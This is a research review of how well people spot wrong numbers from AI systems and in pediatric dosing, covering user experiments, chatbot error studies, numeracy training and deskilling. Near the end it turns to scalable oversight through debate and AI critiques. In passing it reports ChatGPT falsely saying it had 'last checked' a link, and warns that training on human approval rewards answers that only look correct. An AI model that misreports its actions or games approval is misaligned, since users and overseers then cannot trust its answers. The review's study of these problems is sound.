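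Patient Safety Solutions' *More 10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2021) describes an older study at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, where staff recorded 252 tenfold errors in five years, 123 of which were intercepted. Pharmacists and nurses caught the most, presumably while dispensing the medicine or preparing to give it. U.S. Pharmacist's *When Poor Math Skills, Inattention Can Do Real Harm* quotes the researchers' finding that pharmacists intercepted more than any other group. Doctors, patients and families caught a few. The errors arose at every stage, most often in prescribing and giving the medicine.

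Hospitals caught 60% of the reported tenfold errors in Wales and 49% in Toronto, but these figures don't show what share of all such errors they catch. If another 50 errors in Wales had reached children without anyone noticing, the reports would be the same, but staff would have caught only 30%. The figures could instead be too low, because a pharmacist who quietly corrects a dose may not file a report.

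Filming staff gives a better idea of how many errors go unreported. Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, filmed doctors and nurses treating a simulated child in an emergency. The teams gave 180 doses, and 52 contained an error. About half of these errors changed the dose or its rate by more than a quarter, and six were severe. Staff noticed two of the 52 afterwards. If they had reported only those two, the records would have missed 96% of the errors that reached the patient. Staff had little time to check anything in these emergencies, and most of the errors were far smaller than tenfold, so the share missed on an ordinary ward may be lower.

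Even a tenfold error can get past several trained people in a row. In a case that British safety investigators examined, a four-year-old weighing 15.2 kilograms needed dalteparin, a drug against blood clots, at 100 units per kilogram twice a day, or 1,520 units per dose. The doctor meant to round this to 1,500 but entered 15,000 in the hospital's prescribing system, which would be the dose for a person weighing 150 kilograms. Nobody who approved, dispensed, checked or gave the medicine noticed, and the child received the wrong dose five times in three days.

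Daniel Hawcutt, a specialist in children's medicines, says in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Fatal mistakes* that staff cannot develop an "intuitive feel" for children's doses because the right dose depends on weight. Nearly all adults take the same dose of a common drug, such as 400 milligrams of ibuprofen, so staff come to know the number. But a newborn may weigh 5 kilograms and a teenager 50, so a dose ten times too large for the newborn is correct for the teenager. In the model's terms, s is large even for an expert, unless the expert considers the dose and the weight together.

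Software does not reliably make up for this. In a 2019 study described by The Pharmaceutical Journal, seven electronic prescribing systems in 22 British hospital trusts let through 90.7% of the incorrect orders without an alert. Software can also create the error. Patient Safety Solutions reports that after a Windows upgrade in 2021, computers in several Australian hospitals began to repeat the last digit of a dose, so that 17 milligrams became 177. This fault makes any whole-number dose ten to eleven times the intended size, which a nurse may well notice in a familiar drug. It would also turn 2.5 into 2.55, a change that nobody would notice and that would seldom matter.

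Patient Safety Solutions also complains that nurses used to ask themselves whether a dose made sense, but that this "mental double check" has faded as hospitals came to trust computers. This is one commentator's impression, though it fits the evidence from controlled studies of professionals who use automated aids. The hospital reports cannot settle the matter because they seldom record whether the person who caught an error thought the number looked odd or recalculated it.

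Patients and families occasionally caught errors that staff had missed. A parent who has measured out the same medicine every evening for months may know the usual dose better than a nurse who met the child that morning.

### Wrong numbers from AI products

The AI errors at the start of this report were much smaller than the "million dollars each" error. The £85,000 limit on deposit protection that ChatGPT gave in March 2026 was about 30% too low, and the £25,000 ISA allowance that two chatbots did not correct in September 2025 was 25% too high. In the detection model, a saver who knew both amounts as well as a regular shopper knows the price of bread would reject the deposit limit about 31% of the time and the allowance about 15% of the time. Real savers would probably do worse, because many already believe the wrong figure.

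Lay readers had even less chance of spotting the wrong "normal" ranges for liver blood tests in Google's search summaries, because few people know any such range. But laboratories often print their own range beside a patient's result, so someone who checked the summary against a lab report, rather than judging whether its numbers looked plausible, might have noticed that the ranges disagreed.

People who knew the subject found these errors by looking for them. Which? tested chatbots on subjects its researchers could judge, and a savings journalist caught the old deposit limit. Absurd figures are less likely to be reported publicly. A driver who reads that a tank of petrol costs £600, for example, will probably ask again and tell nobody. So the published cases probably overrepresent believable errors, and they cannot show how often AI products give absurd numbers or how often users catch them.

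### How often AI systems get numbers wrong

How much weight a suspicion deserves depends on how often the system is wrong, and this changes quickly from one model to the next. Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, gave four models ten problems of each of three kinds and ran every problem three times. The table shows how many of the 30 answers were right:

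| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two five-digit numbers | 2 | 4 | 28 | 30 |
| Find two numbers from their sum and product | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Find whole numbers that fit an equation with powers | 8 | 20 | 21 | 25 |

GPT-4o got nearly all of the multiplications wrong, while o1 got them all right, although OpenAI released the two models within a year of each other. Users who judge "AI" by what they saw a year ago, or by the free version of a product, may therefore trust it far too much or far too little.

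Mistakes in the multiplications often came at the last step, when the model added up the partial results. Letting two copies of GPT-4o discuss each problem raised its score on the multiplications from 2 to 14. The second task is the easiest for a user to check, because anyone can add and multiply the two numbers in the answer.

The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are far more capable, so none of these percentages applies to a chatbot in late 2026. Zhang and Graf also chose problems they expected models to get wrong and gave the models no calculator. They did not test questions about rules and reference values, such as the deposit limit and the liver ranges.

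### What people say they do and what they do

When asked how they judge a chatbot's answers, people describe something like a plausibility check. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*. Most could assess an answer's accuracy when they knew the subject, and others relied on outside checks. Participants mentioned errors mainly in technical topics and creative tasks.

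That would be a sensible policy, but the interviews are weak evidence that people follow it. Gaba and colleagues mainly studied how people of different genders see bias in ChatGPT, and most of the participants were in their twenties. People can also describe only the errors they noticed, so someone who has accepted ten wrong figures about tax and caught one about football may sincerely report being able to spot wrong figures.

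Logged conversations show what users do after they notice a mistake. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, searched WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and analysed 24 in which users recognised an error and pursued it over several messages. Users often contradicted the chatbot with something they knew. Some tested it with a question they already knew the answer to, some asked whether it had made its answer up or deceived them, and some simply complained.

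The quotation in Erdal's title comes from a user who wanted the software page for a particular laptop. ChatGPT kept apologising and supplying another wrong link until the user gave up and said they would have to find it themselves. ChatGPT then suggested that the link might have changed since it "last checked", although it had never checked. The user could recognise the errors because the links didn't lead to the right page, but a wrong price or tax rate has no such visible sign.

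Users can estimate how reliable a chatbot is by asking it a question they know the answer to before asking about something unfamiliar. This works only if the two questions are about equally hard. For example, a chatbot might correctly state last year's deposit limit but get this year's wrong.

The 24 conversations cannot show how often users catch errors. Erdal found them by searching for phrases that signal trouble and for repeated apologies from the chatbot, which excluded users who missed the error and users who noticed it but left without saying so. Even within the sample, some users recognised a wrong answer but withheld the correct one or did not mention the mistake. Counting complaints would therefore understate how often users notice errors.

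Users say they rely on their own knowledge when they have some, and their behavior matches. It is doubtful that they check elsewhere when they lack that knowledge, as interviewees said they would. Chat logs cannot test this because they don't record visits to other websites. The experiments on choosing an SUV and learning statistics are a better test because participants knew little about the subject. Few of those who got a wrong answer seem to have looked any further. People may be more careful outside an experiment, when their own savings or medicine are at stake.

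## Trials of ways to help people notice wrong numbers

Many people in the experiments described so far missed errors they could have caught. Researchers have tried to help by changing the chatbot's answers, how people use them, the training people get and the tools they have. A useful aid makes people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones.

Only some of these trials used numbers, and most of the errors in the trials were believable. The trials are therefore better evidence of how people respond to help than of how often they would catch an absurd figure.

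### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A made-up AI system called Theta got half of them wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to web pages, both, or neither.

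| Theta gave | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| the answer only | 78% | 33% |
| an explanation | 83% | 22% |
| sources | 68% | 27% |
| an explanation and sources | 77% | 20% |

People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. On these questions, as in the bat-and-ball problem, the wrong answer was more plausible than the right one.

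Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Seeing sources led people to accept fewer wrong answers and reject fewer right ones. Sources helped less when the answer also came with an explanation, as answers from commercial chatbots usually do.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and ignored them. The links may not explain this whole gap, because the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even people who clicked usually got these questions wrong, although the linked pages were relevant and generally accurate.

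Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. No right answer came with a contradiction, so the trial can't show whether a harmless slip in the explanation would make people reject a right answer.

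In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if the first square gets one grain and the number doubles on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first and found the mistake only after checking sources. The participant could hardly have noticed it from the size of the number, because the right answer is also far too large to picture.

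### Tone and length

People notice more contradictions when asked to look for them. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI explanation each and asked whether it contained an error. The explanations justified moral judgements about a picture and a short scenario, so few would have involved numbers. People flagged 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those that skipped a necessary step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations.

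Confident wording, such as "clear" or "without doubt", lowered by about two fifths the odds that people flagged an error, compared with neutral wording. It did not change how much people agreed with the AI's judgement or trusted it. The estimate covers both sound and flawed explanations, so confident wording may also have reduced false alarms.

After finding that statistics learners rarely reported a chatbot's mistakes, Li and colleagues tested two changes to the chatbot. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors involving faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other resources more often. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, with mixed effects on how much they learned. Because the warning appeared on every reply, learners could not use it to identify which replies to doubt. Some seem to have responded by using the chatbot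 less. Li and colleagues conclude that such a chatbot needs a more credible signal of uncertainty and a way to keep these learners engaged.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared three ways of making people think harder about a language model's advice. About 400 people answered two logic questions from an American law-school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They gave their own answer first, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again.

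One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a reminder at the end to verify the information, and a third saw it with the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red and pink. A fourth group saw the reasoning without the answer, so for the jars they had to do the last division themselves.

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, "worse" advice was further from the true count than the person's own guess, and people counted as following it if they moved their guess more than halfway towards it.

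| Advice | Law test: wrong advice followed | Law test: right advice rejected | Jars: worse advice followed | Jars: better advice not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| with a reminder | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| with highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| without the answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the law test, only the reminder led people to follow wrong advice less often and right advice more often. Hiding the answer and highlighting each made people follow wrong advice less often, but seem to have made them follow right advice less often too. The evidence for the reminder is weak, because the researchers made many comparisons and this one only just reached statistical significance.

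None of the three changes reliably helped with the jars. People who had to finish the calculation themselves followed better and worse advice equally often, so they were no longer telling the two apart. They also spent far longer on the advice.

The reminder may work less well in everyday use. The researchers warn that people learn to ignore a notice that never changes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial it describes, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses.

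### Why the jars were harder

On the law test, people could compare the advice with the passage in front of them, but there was much less in the photographs of the jars to compare it with. One sample of advice for the chickpea jar used an assumed height of 10 centimetres and width of 6, and gave an answer of 544 chickpeas. Another used 12 by 7 and gave 887. Both sizes are believable for a small jar, but the second gives an answer 63% higher. The jar held 403. A reminder to verify the advice was of little use, because the researchers had asked people not to consult anything else.

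Both calculations also contained an error that people could have found by thinking. They divided the volume of the jar by the volume of a chickpea, as if chickpeas packed together without gaps. The advice about jellybeans assumed that the beans filled about 65% of the space. Applying the same percentage to the chickpeas would have lowered 544 to about 354 and 887 to about 577, both much closer to the truth. But in the trial by Park and colleagues, people flagged missing steps like this one least often.

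People's own guesses were not much help either. They were off by 46% on average before the advice and by 47% after it. If everyone had kept whichever number was closer, their own or the model's, the average error would have been 29%. So people had useful information but could not tell which number to trust. Bad advice could also improve a guess. Someone who had guessed 150 chickpeas would get closer by adopting an answer of 250, although both are far too low.

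### Teaching people where a model fails

People can learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, rather than judge each answer. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues taught people such patterns for GPT-3.5, but the lessons did not help them answer more exam questions correctly when using the model.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that this was the wrong test, because someone may rightly decide not to use the model for a problem and still be unable to solve it. They asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, taught them the same patterns, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 people became better at predicting when the model would fail.

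People's predictions improved from 60% to 92% correct for elementary mathematics but fell from 50% to 31% for high-school statistics, apparently because people applied lessons to questions the lessons didn't fit. The study reports a single score for all predictions, so it doesn't show how often people learned to avoid the model when it would have been right. The study also had no untaught group for comparison, people saw the same questions twice, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends.

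Such lessons also go out of date. Stringham and colleagues looked for school mathematics skills on which a model failed at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5, which accounted for 38% of its errors, but only one for the newer GPT-4o, which accounted for 11%. A user taught to watch for that skill would have had no warning of the other 89%. As models improve, fewer of their mistakes may follow a pattern simple enough to teach.

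### Practice at estimating

Better knowledge of ordinary quantities would help with any AI model, because the user's own guesses would be closer to the truth.

Ranney, Rinne and colleagues (2008), in *Designing and Assessing Numeracy Training for Journalists*, tested a numeracy course on 55 graduate journalism students. The course involved four and a half hours of class and about 20 hours of homework. Students practised estimating, learned to break a quantity into parts, and received a list of 40 figures worth knowing, on topics such as population, housing and crime. Two classes took the course early in the term, while three others served as a comparison group and took it later.

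After the course, the early group's estimation errors were about 36% smaller than the comparison group's results would have predicted, or 20% smaller when a few extreme answers are excluded. The early group's scores on basic mathematics rose from 68% to 81%, while the comparison group's barely changed.

The students were not asked to spot wrong numbers, but the detection model gives a rough estimate of how much such training might help with that. If it reduced s for an unfamiliar quantity from 0.5 to 0.4, and the user still rejected 4.6% of right answers, the chance of catching a tenfold error would rise from 50% to 69%. The chance of catching a doubled figure would rise only from 9% to 11%. The training would therefore help mainly with large errors, and few users would spend 25 hours on it.

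Schools teach a similar skill through Fermi estimates, in which students split a hard question into parts that are easier to guess, then combine the guesses. In teaching material from the Lawrence Hall of Science (2026), an estimate is good enough if it has the right power of ten. When a single estimate is too hard, students name the lowest and highest plausible values. Setting such a range before reading an AI answer is also useful, because any figure outside it deserves a second look. The method has spread, but *Fermi problems as tools for understanding number generation and Benford's law* notes a lack of empirical studies of whether it works.

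Another option is a whole course in numeracy. HEQCO's *An Evaluation of the Numeracy Course Numbers for Life at McMaster University* (2024) compared students' scores before and after one. The number of students with a low rating on one question fell from 70 to 44. Before the course, many of the weaker answers had correct calculations but a vague or wrong interpretation. The weakest students gained most, but people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next even without teaching.

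### Learning how big a billion is

The string-colouring exercise took only ten minutes. The whole string represented a billion bacteria, and students coloured the length they thought represented a million. The instructor then had them fold the string in half. Each half represented 500 million bacteria, so a million should cover one five-hundredth of it. Students who had coloured too much could see that 500 pieces of that length would not fit.

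Guay and colleagues randomly assigned about half of their 52 students to this exercise and showed the rest an unrelated video. Both groups got better at placing numbers on a line. The exercise group improved more, but the difference could be due to chance. Attempting the task may have been enough to make students think about how large the numbers were.

After the exercise, students rated the same kind of spending cut in news stories as less important, by about three quarters of a standard deviation, and the change was still there eight weeks later. The other group's ratings hardly changed. This is promising because students applied the lesson to figures that had nothing to do with string. But the cuts in the stories were all small shares of the budget or deficit, so a student who had only learned to call every cut small would have shown the same change.

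### Restating a figure in familiar terms

Users can also make a figure easier to judge by converting it into an amount they know. Ranney and colleagues mention a 2005 report on the American broadcaster National Public Radio that a Danish company was losing $200 million a day in the Middle East after a newspaper published controversial cartoons. The real figure was $2 million a day.

Few listeners know how much a Danish company sells in the Middle East, but they can restate the loss as a yearly amount for each person in Denmark, which had about 5.4 million people:

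$200 million × 365 days = $73 billion a year

$73 billion / 5.4 million people = about $13,500 per person

A loss that large in a single region is hard to believe for one company in so small a country. The correct figure comes to about $135 per person, which seems plausible. The listener needs only a rough idea of Denmark's population, because an estimate of 3 million or 10 million would lead to the same conclusion.

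Teachers use the same idea. A blog post by Cetis, a British centre for educational technology, describes a Royal Statistical Society exercise that restates government budgets as one person's annual or weekly budget. The best evidence for restating comes from the experiments by Boyce-Jacino and colleagues, where seeing costs per head made people slightly better at ranking government programmes. The researchers gave people the converted figures, whereas someone reading an AI answer has to think of converting the number.

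A chatbot could do the conversion itself and add "about $13,500 for every person in Denmark" to its answer. This would give the user a second chance to notice an error without any extra work. It would not help if the chatbot also got the conversion wrong, or if the user could not judge the new figure any better than the old one.

### A search button beside the chatbot

Many people now have web search open alongside a chatbot, so they can check an answer with little effort. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen and a search button below it. Half the answers were wrong. One question was in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and the chatbot answered either 2009, which was right, or 2000. A browser extension recorded which pages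 people opened.

Checking was mostly a habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answer. The wrong answers evidently did not look odd enough to prompt a search, which is unsurprising when the choice is between 2000 and 2009.

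When people thought a question would be hard for the chatbot, they were more likely to search the web and to reject its answer. Rejecting the answer helped them when it was wrong and hurt them when it was right, as we would expect if they were generally suspicious.

People who opened more ordinary web pages did not give better answers overall, but those who consulted other AI tools did. Because people chose where to look, this does not prove that a second chatbot is the better check. Everyone had the search button, so the trial also cannot show how much the button reduced overreliance, only that some overreliance remained.

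Half of the participants had a chatbot with a warm, chatty style and emojis, and their odds of agreeing with it when it was wrong were about twice those of the other participants. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance, but it may make people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong.

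### When an organisation provides the chatbot

People may be less inclined to check a chatbot on the website of their bank, hospital or airline, because they assume its answers are official. Blanchard and colleagues found little direct evidence about such chatbots. They note that a company may warn customers about errors while advertising the same chatbot as reliable, which could cancel out the warning. The warning may also fail to protect the company. In a 2024 Canadian case, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

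The review by Blanchard and colleagues also shows how little researchers know about whether people notice errors. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Nearly all of the 18 studies measured reliance, but by their classification only two examined scepticism. A person who accepts a wrong number may never have doubted it, or may have doubted it and failed to find the error, and these people need different help. In one study in the review, people who relied heavily on a chatbot sometimes hesitated over false information but accepted it anyway.

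None of the 18 studies compared different kinds of content, so nobody has shown whether people are naturally more careful with a price or a dose than with other statements, or whether a warning specifically about numbers would work better than a general one. Blanchard and colleagues see promise in more specific warnings, citing trials in three subject areas where descriptions of an AI system's typical failures helped people detect its errors.

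### Checks that run before the user sees the number

Software can do some plausibility checks and flag or withhold a number before anyone reads it. The simplest check compares the number with a hard limit, such as 100% for a share of voters. This check almost never rejects a right answer if the program correctly identifies what the number measures.

Checks against a normal range require more context, such as the patient's weight. A limit on the total dose might not have stopped the child's tenfold overdose of dalteparin, because the same amount can be right for a much heavier patient. But dividing the dose by the child's weight gives nearly 1,000 units per kilogram instead of the intended 100, which a program could flag immediately.

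A program could also check whether a model's numbers are consistent with each other. In the answer about Brazil, it would divide 213 million by 430 million, get 49.5%, and find that this is less than two thirds. To catch unit errors, it could ask the model for the same answer in metres and again in centimetres, then check whether the second number is a hundred times the first. This should make errors particularly easy to catch in models like Mistral Small 4, whose wrong answers were often off by an exact power of ten.

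These checks would miss many of the errors that users miss. The old £85,000 limit on deposit protection, for example, is within any sensible range, has the right unit and contradicts nothing else in the answer. To catch it, the system would have to look up the current limit. Blanchard and colleagues mention that organisations can reduce such errors by using systems that base their answers on verified documents, and by having people review some answers before users see them.

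The base rate of errors matters for software as much as for people. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is wrong by a factor of ten, and that a range check catches all of these but also flags 1% of correct answers. In 10,000 answers, it would flag 10 wrong answers and about 100 correct ones, so about nine flags in ten would be false alarms. Users would then have good reason to start ignoring the flags.

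The evidence on how people respond to such flags comes from related fields. Outlier warnings led people to correct a flawed pricing model more, but still not enough. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, correct alerts helped students greatly, but students missed dangerous medicines more often when the system flagged the wrong one than when it gave no alerts. An automatic check on AI answers could have the same drawback if users assume every unflagged number is correct.

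## What happens when AI works beyond users' intuitions

To judge whether a number is plausible, people need a rough idea of what it should be. As they give AI systems harder work, more of the results will be numbers they have no such idea about. For example, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems in *TheoPhysEval* how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, would turn into light inside a solid. The answer is a rate in electronvolts, and few people could say even roughly how large it should be.

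In the detection model, someone whose guesses are typically off by a factor of ten (s = 1) would reject an answer ten times too large about 16% of the time. Someone whose guesses are typically off by a factor of a hundred (s = 2) would reject it about 7% of the time. They would reject right answers almost as often (4.6%), so their objections give almost no information about whether an answer is right.

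The experiments on cargo space and country populations showed that people struggle even with much more ordinary quantities.

### Physics answers that experts wrongly marked as errors

The test by Chandra and colleagues shows that AI can work beyond even the intuitions of experts, which are better than those of lay users. They collected 50 unpublished problems from physicists in many specialities. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI. Each answer was easy to verify against a known solution but hard to guess, so a plausibility check would rarely help.

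GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model with access to web search and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and three other models solved between 21 and 34. No model solved the problem that GPT-6 Astra missed, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve.

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They then went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case. Most of the answers first marked wrong were therefore right, as the base-rate argument predicts for a system that rarely fails.

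These physicists had done full calculations, so they had far more to go on than a feeling that a number looked odd. They rechecked their work only because it disagreed with the model's. If a physicist and Astra had made the same mistake, nobody would have noticed. That is a real possibility because some of the physicists had used AI to help solve their problems.

The stronger models' mistakes were also harder to spot. On a problem in four-dimensional spacetime, two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used formulas from a paper about five dimensions. Chandra and colleagues say that some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert. Opus made subtler errors. On one problem it took its starting values from a relevant published paper instead of from the question, a mistake similar to that of the chatbots that gave British travellers American insurance rules.

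This is evidence that errors become rarer and less obvious as models improve, but not that they become numerically smaller, because Chandra and colleagues do not report how far off the wrong answers were. A subtle mistake in a formula can still change the result by a factor of a thousand, and users who don't know what size of number to expect won't notice.

### Whether skill fades with disuse

People who leave calculations to AI may also lose some of the skill they need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done in the three months after,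 when the doctors had AI only on some days.

Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This was a drop of six percentage points, though the data are consistent with a drop of anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

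However, the doctors may not have become less skilled. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme during the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, the doctors may have been busier and the patients may have differed. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this important because that time could strongly affect how many growths the doctors found. Zhou adds that it is unclear how patients ended up in the group examined without AI, and that the doctors' initial detection rate was low by American standards.

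A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
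|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group performed measurably better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth could have fallen by as much as 24% or risen by as much as 12%. The Polish estimate, a fall of 31%, lies outside that range, but it is so imprecise that the two results could still be compatible. The trials also used different AI systems and counted different growths, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase.

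The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Given that and the Norwegian result, the evidence that a few months of AI use makes doctors worse is weak. Neither study covers years of use or people who never learned the skill properly.

Finding growths during a colonoscopy is also a different skill from judging a price. Shoppers stay familiar with the price of bread by buying it, even if a chatbot does their household accounts. Long use of AI seems more likely to weaken checks that need arithmetic, such as multiplying the price of a credit hour by the number of hours. This is a guess based on how the checks work, and the colonoscopy results don't show whether it is right.

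### Intuitions learned from AI

People increasingly learn from AI what things cost, how long they take and what is normal. If the AI is usually right, this improves their intuitions. But if the AI repeats an error, they can come to accept the error as correct and judge later answers against it.

Suppose a chatbot consistently doubles the price of some repair, and a user has asked about it several times and now knows the doubled price as well as a shopper knows the price of bread. In the model, the user's guess centres on the doubled price. The user rejects that price only 4.6% of the time but rejects the correct price 84% of the time, because a mechanic's correct quote now seems suspiciously low.

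Errors that vary from one answer to the next are less harmful, because a user who sees many of them can still form a fair idea of the typical value. The worst errors are the same every time, like the old limit on deposit protection. This conclusion follows from the model and has not been measured. It suggests keeping a source of numbers that does not depend on the AI, such as past bills or a printed price list.

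### How trust spreads to answers nobody can check

Users learn how reliable an AI system is mainly from answers they can check, then rely on it for answers they can't. Fifty right answers in a row on familiar topics are good evidence that the system is wrong less than about 6% of the time on questions like those. They are much weaker evidence of its accuracy on drug interactions or pension law, because a system can be good at one kind of question and bad at another.

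Users also notice fewer errors on subjects they know less about. Suppose a chatbot gives twice the correct number in one answer out of ten, both on a subject familiar to the user (s = 0.1) and on an unfamiliar one (s = 0.5). In a hundred answers on each, the user would catch about eight of the ten errors on the familiar subject and about one on the other. A user who judged the chatbot's reliability by the errors they caught would therefore trust it more on the unfamiliar subject.

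AI systems fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at others people find hard, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". People usually expect anyone who fails at something simple to fail at something difficult too, so a visible mistake by AI on an easy task can mislead them about how it will do on harder ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to AI errors on easy and hard tasks.

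The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on public record before collecting data. The 577 participants, all American adults, watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Half of the participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw it fail on the most complex.

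Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

| What the researchers expected | What they found |
|---|---|
| More errors lower the bids | Yes: 27 cents after one error, 24 after three, 21 after five |
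| Errors on easy diagrams lower bids more than errors on hard ones | No clear difference: 23 cents and 25 cents |
| The effect of difficulty grows when there are several errors | No |
| Easy errors hurt at least as much as two additional hard ones, within a margin of 5 cents | Yes for three easy errors against five hard ones, not for one against three |

The last result means little, because the 5-cent margin is almost as large as the effect the researchers were trying to measure. Going from one error to five lowered bids by only about 6 cents.

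People also reacted less to the errors than the tool's record seemed to justify. For a 50-cent reward, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents a try, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to 25. By this simple calculation, bids should have fallen by 20 cents, but they fell by 6. Part of the reason may be that success also depended on the participants, who had to write the tool's instructions.

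People did not treat a failure on a simple diagram as a stronger sign of trouble than a failure on a harder one. They may be right, because an AI with uneven abilities can fail at easy tasks and still do well on hard ones. But lay users can often spot only the mistakes on easy tasks. If such a mistake lowers their reliance only slightly, it will do little to protect them on harder questions.

Errors on easy diagrams did, however, lower people's stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones. People who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, though the researchers found this only in a later exploratory analysis. They used only one kind of task and showed every participant which attempts had failed. Anthis and colleagues leave to later research how people apply such lessons from one kind of task to another, such as from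 diagrams to mathematics.

### Helping non-experts judge answers

A user who cannot judge a number faces the same problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. The problem also affects AI systems themselves, because developers train them on people's ratings. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that training on human approval can reward answers for looking good without making them more correct.

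Irving and colleagues proposed one solution, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, often the wrong one.

Early results were mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates failed to help judges answer questions about a text in 2022, but that debate did better than consultancy in 2023, when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In other studies, AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries in 2022 and in computer code in 2024, though the AI critics sometimes invented problems, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward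 Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

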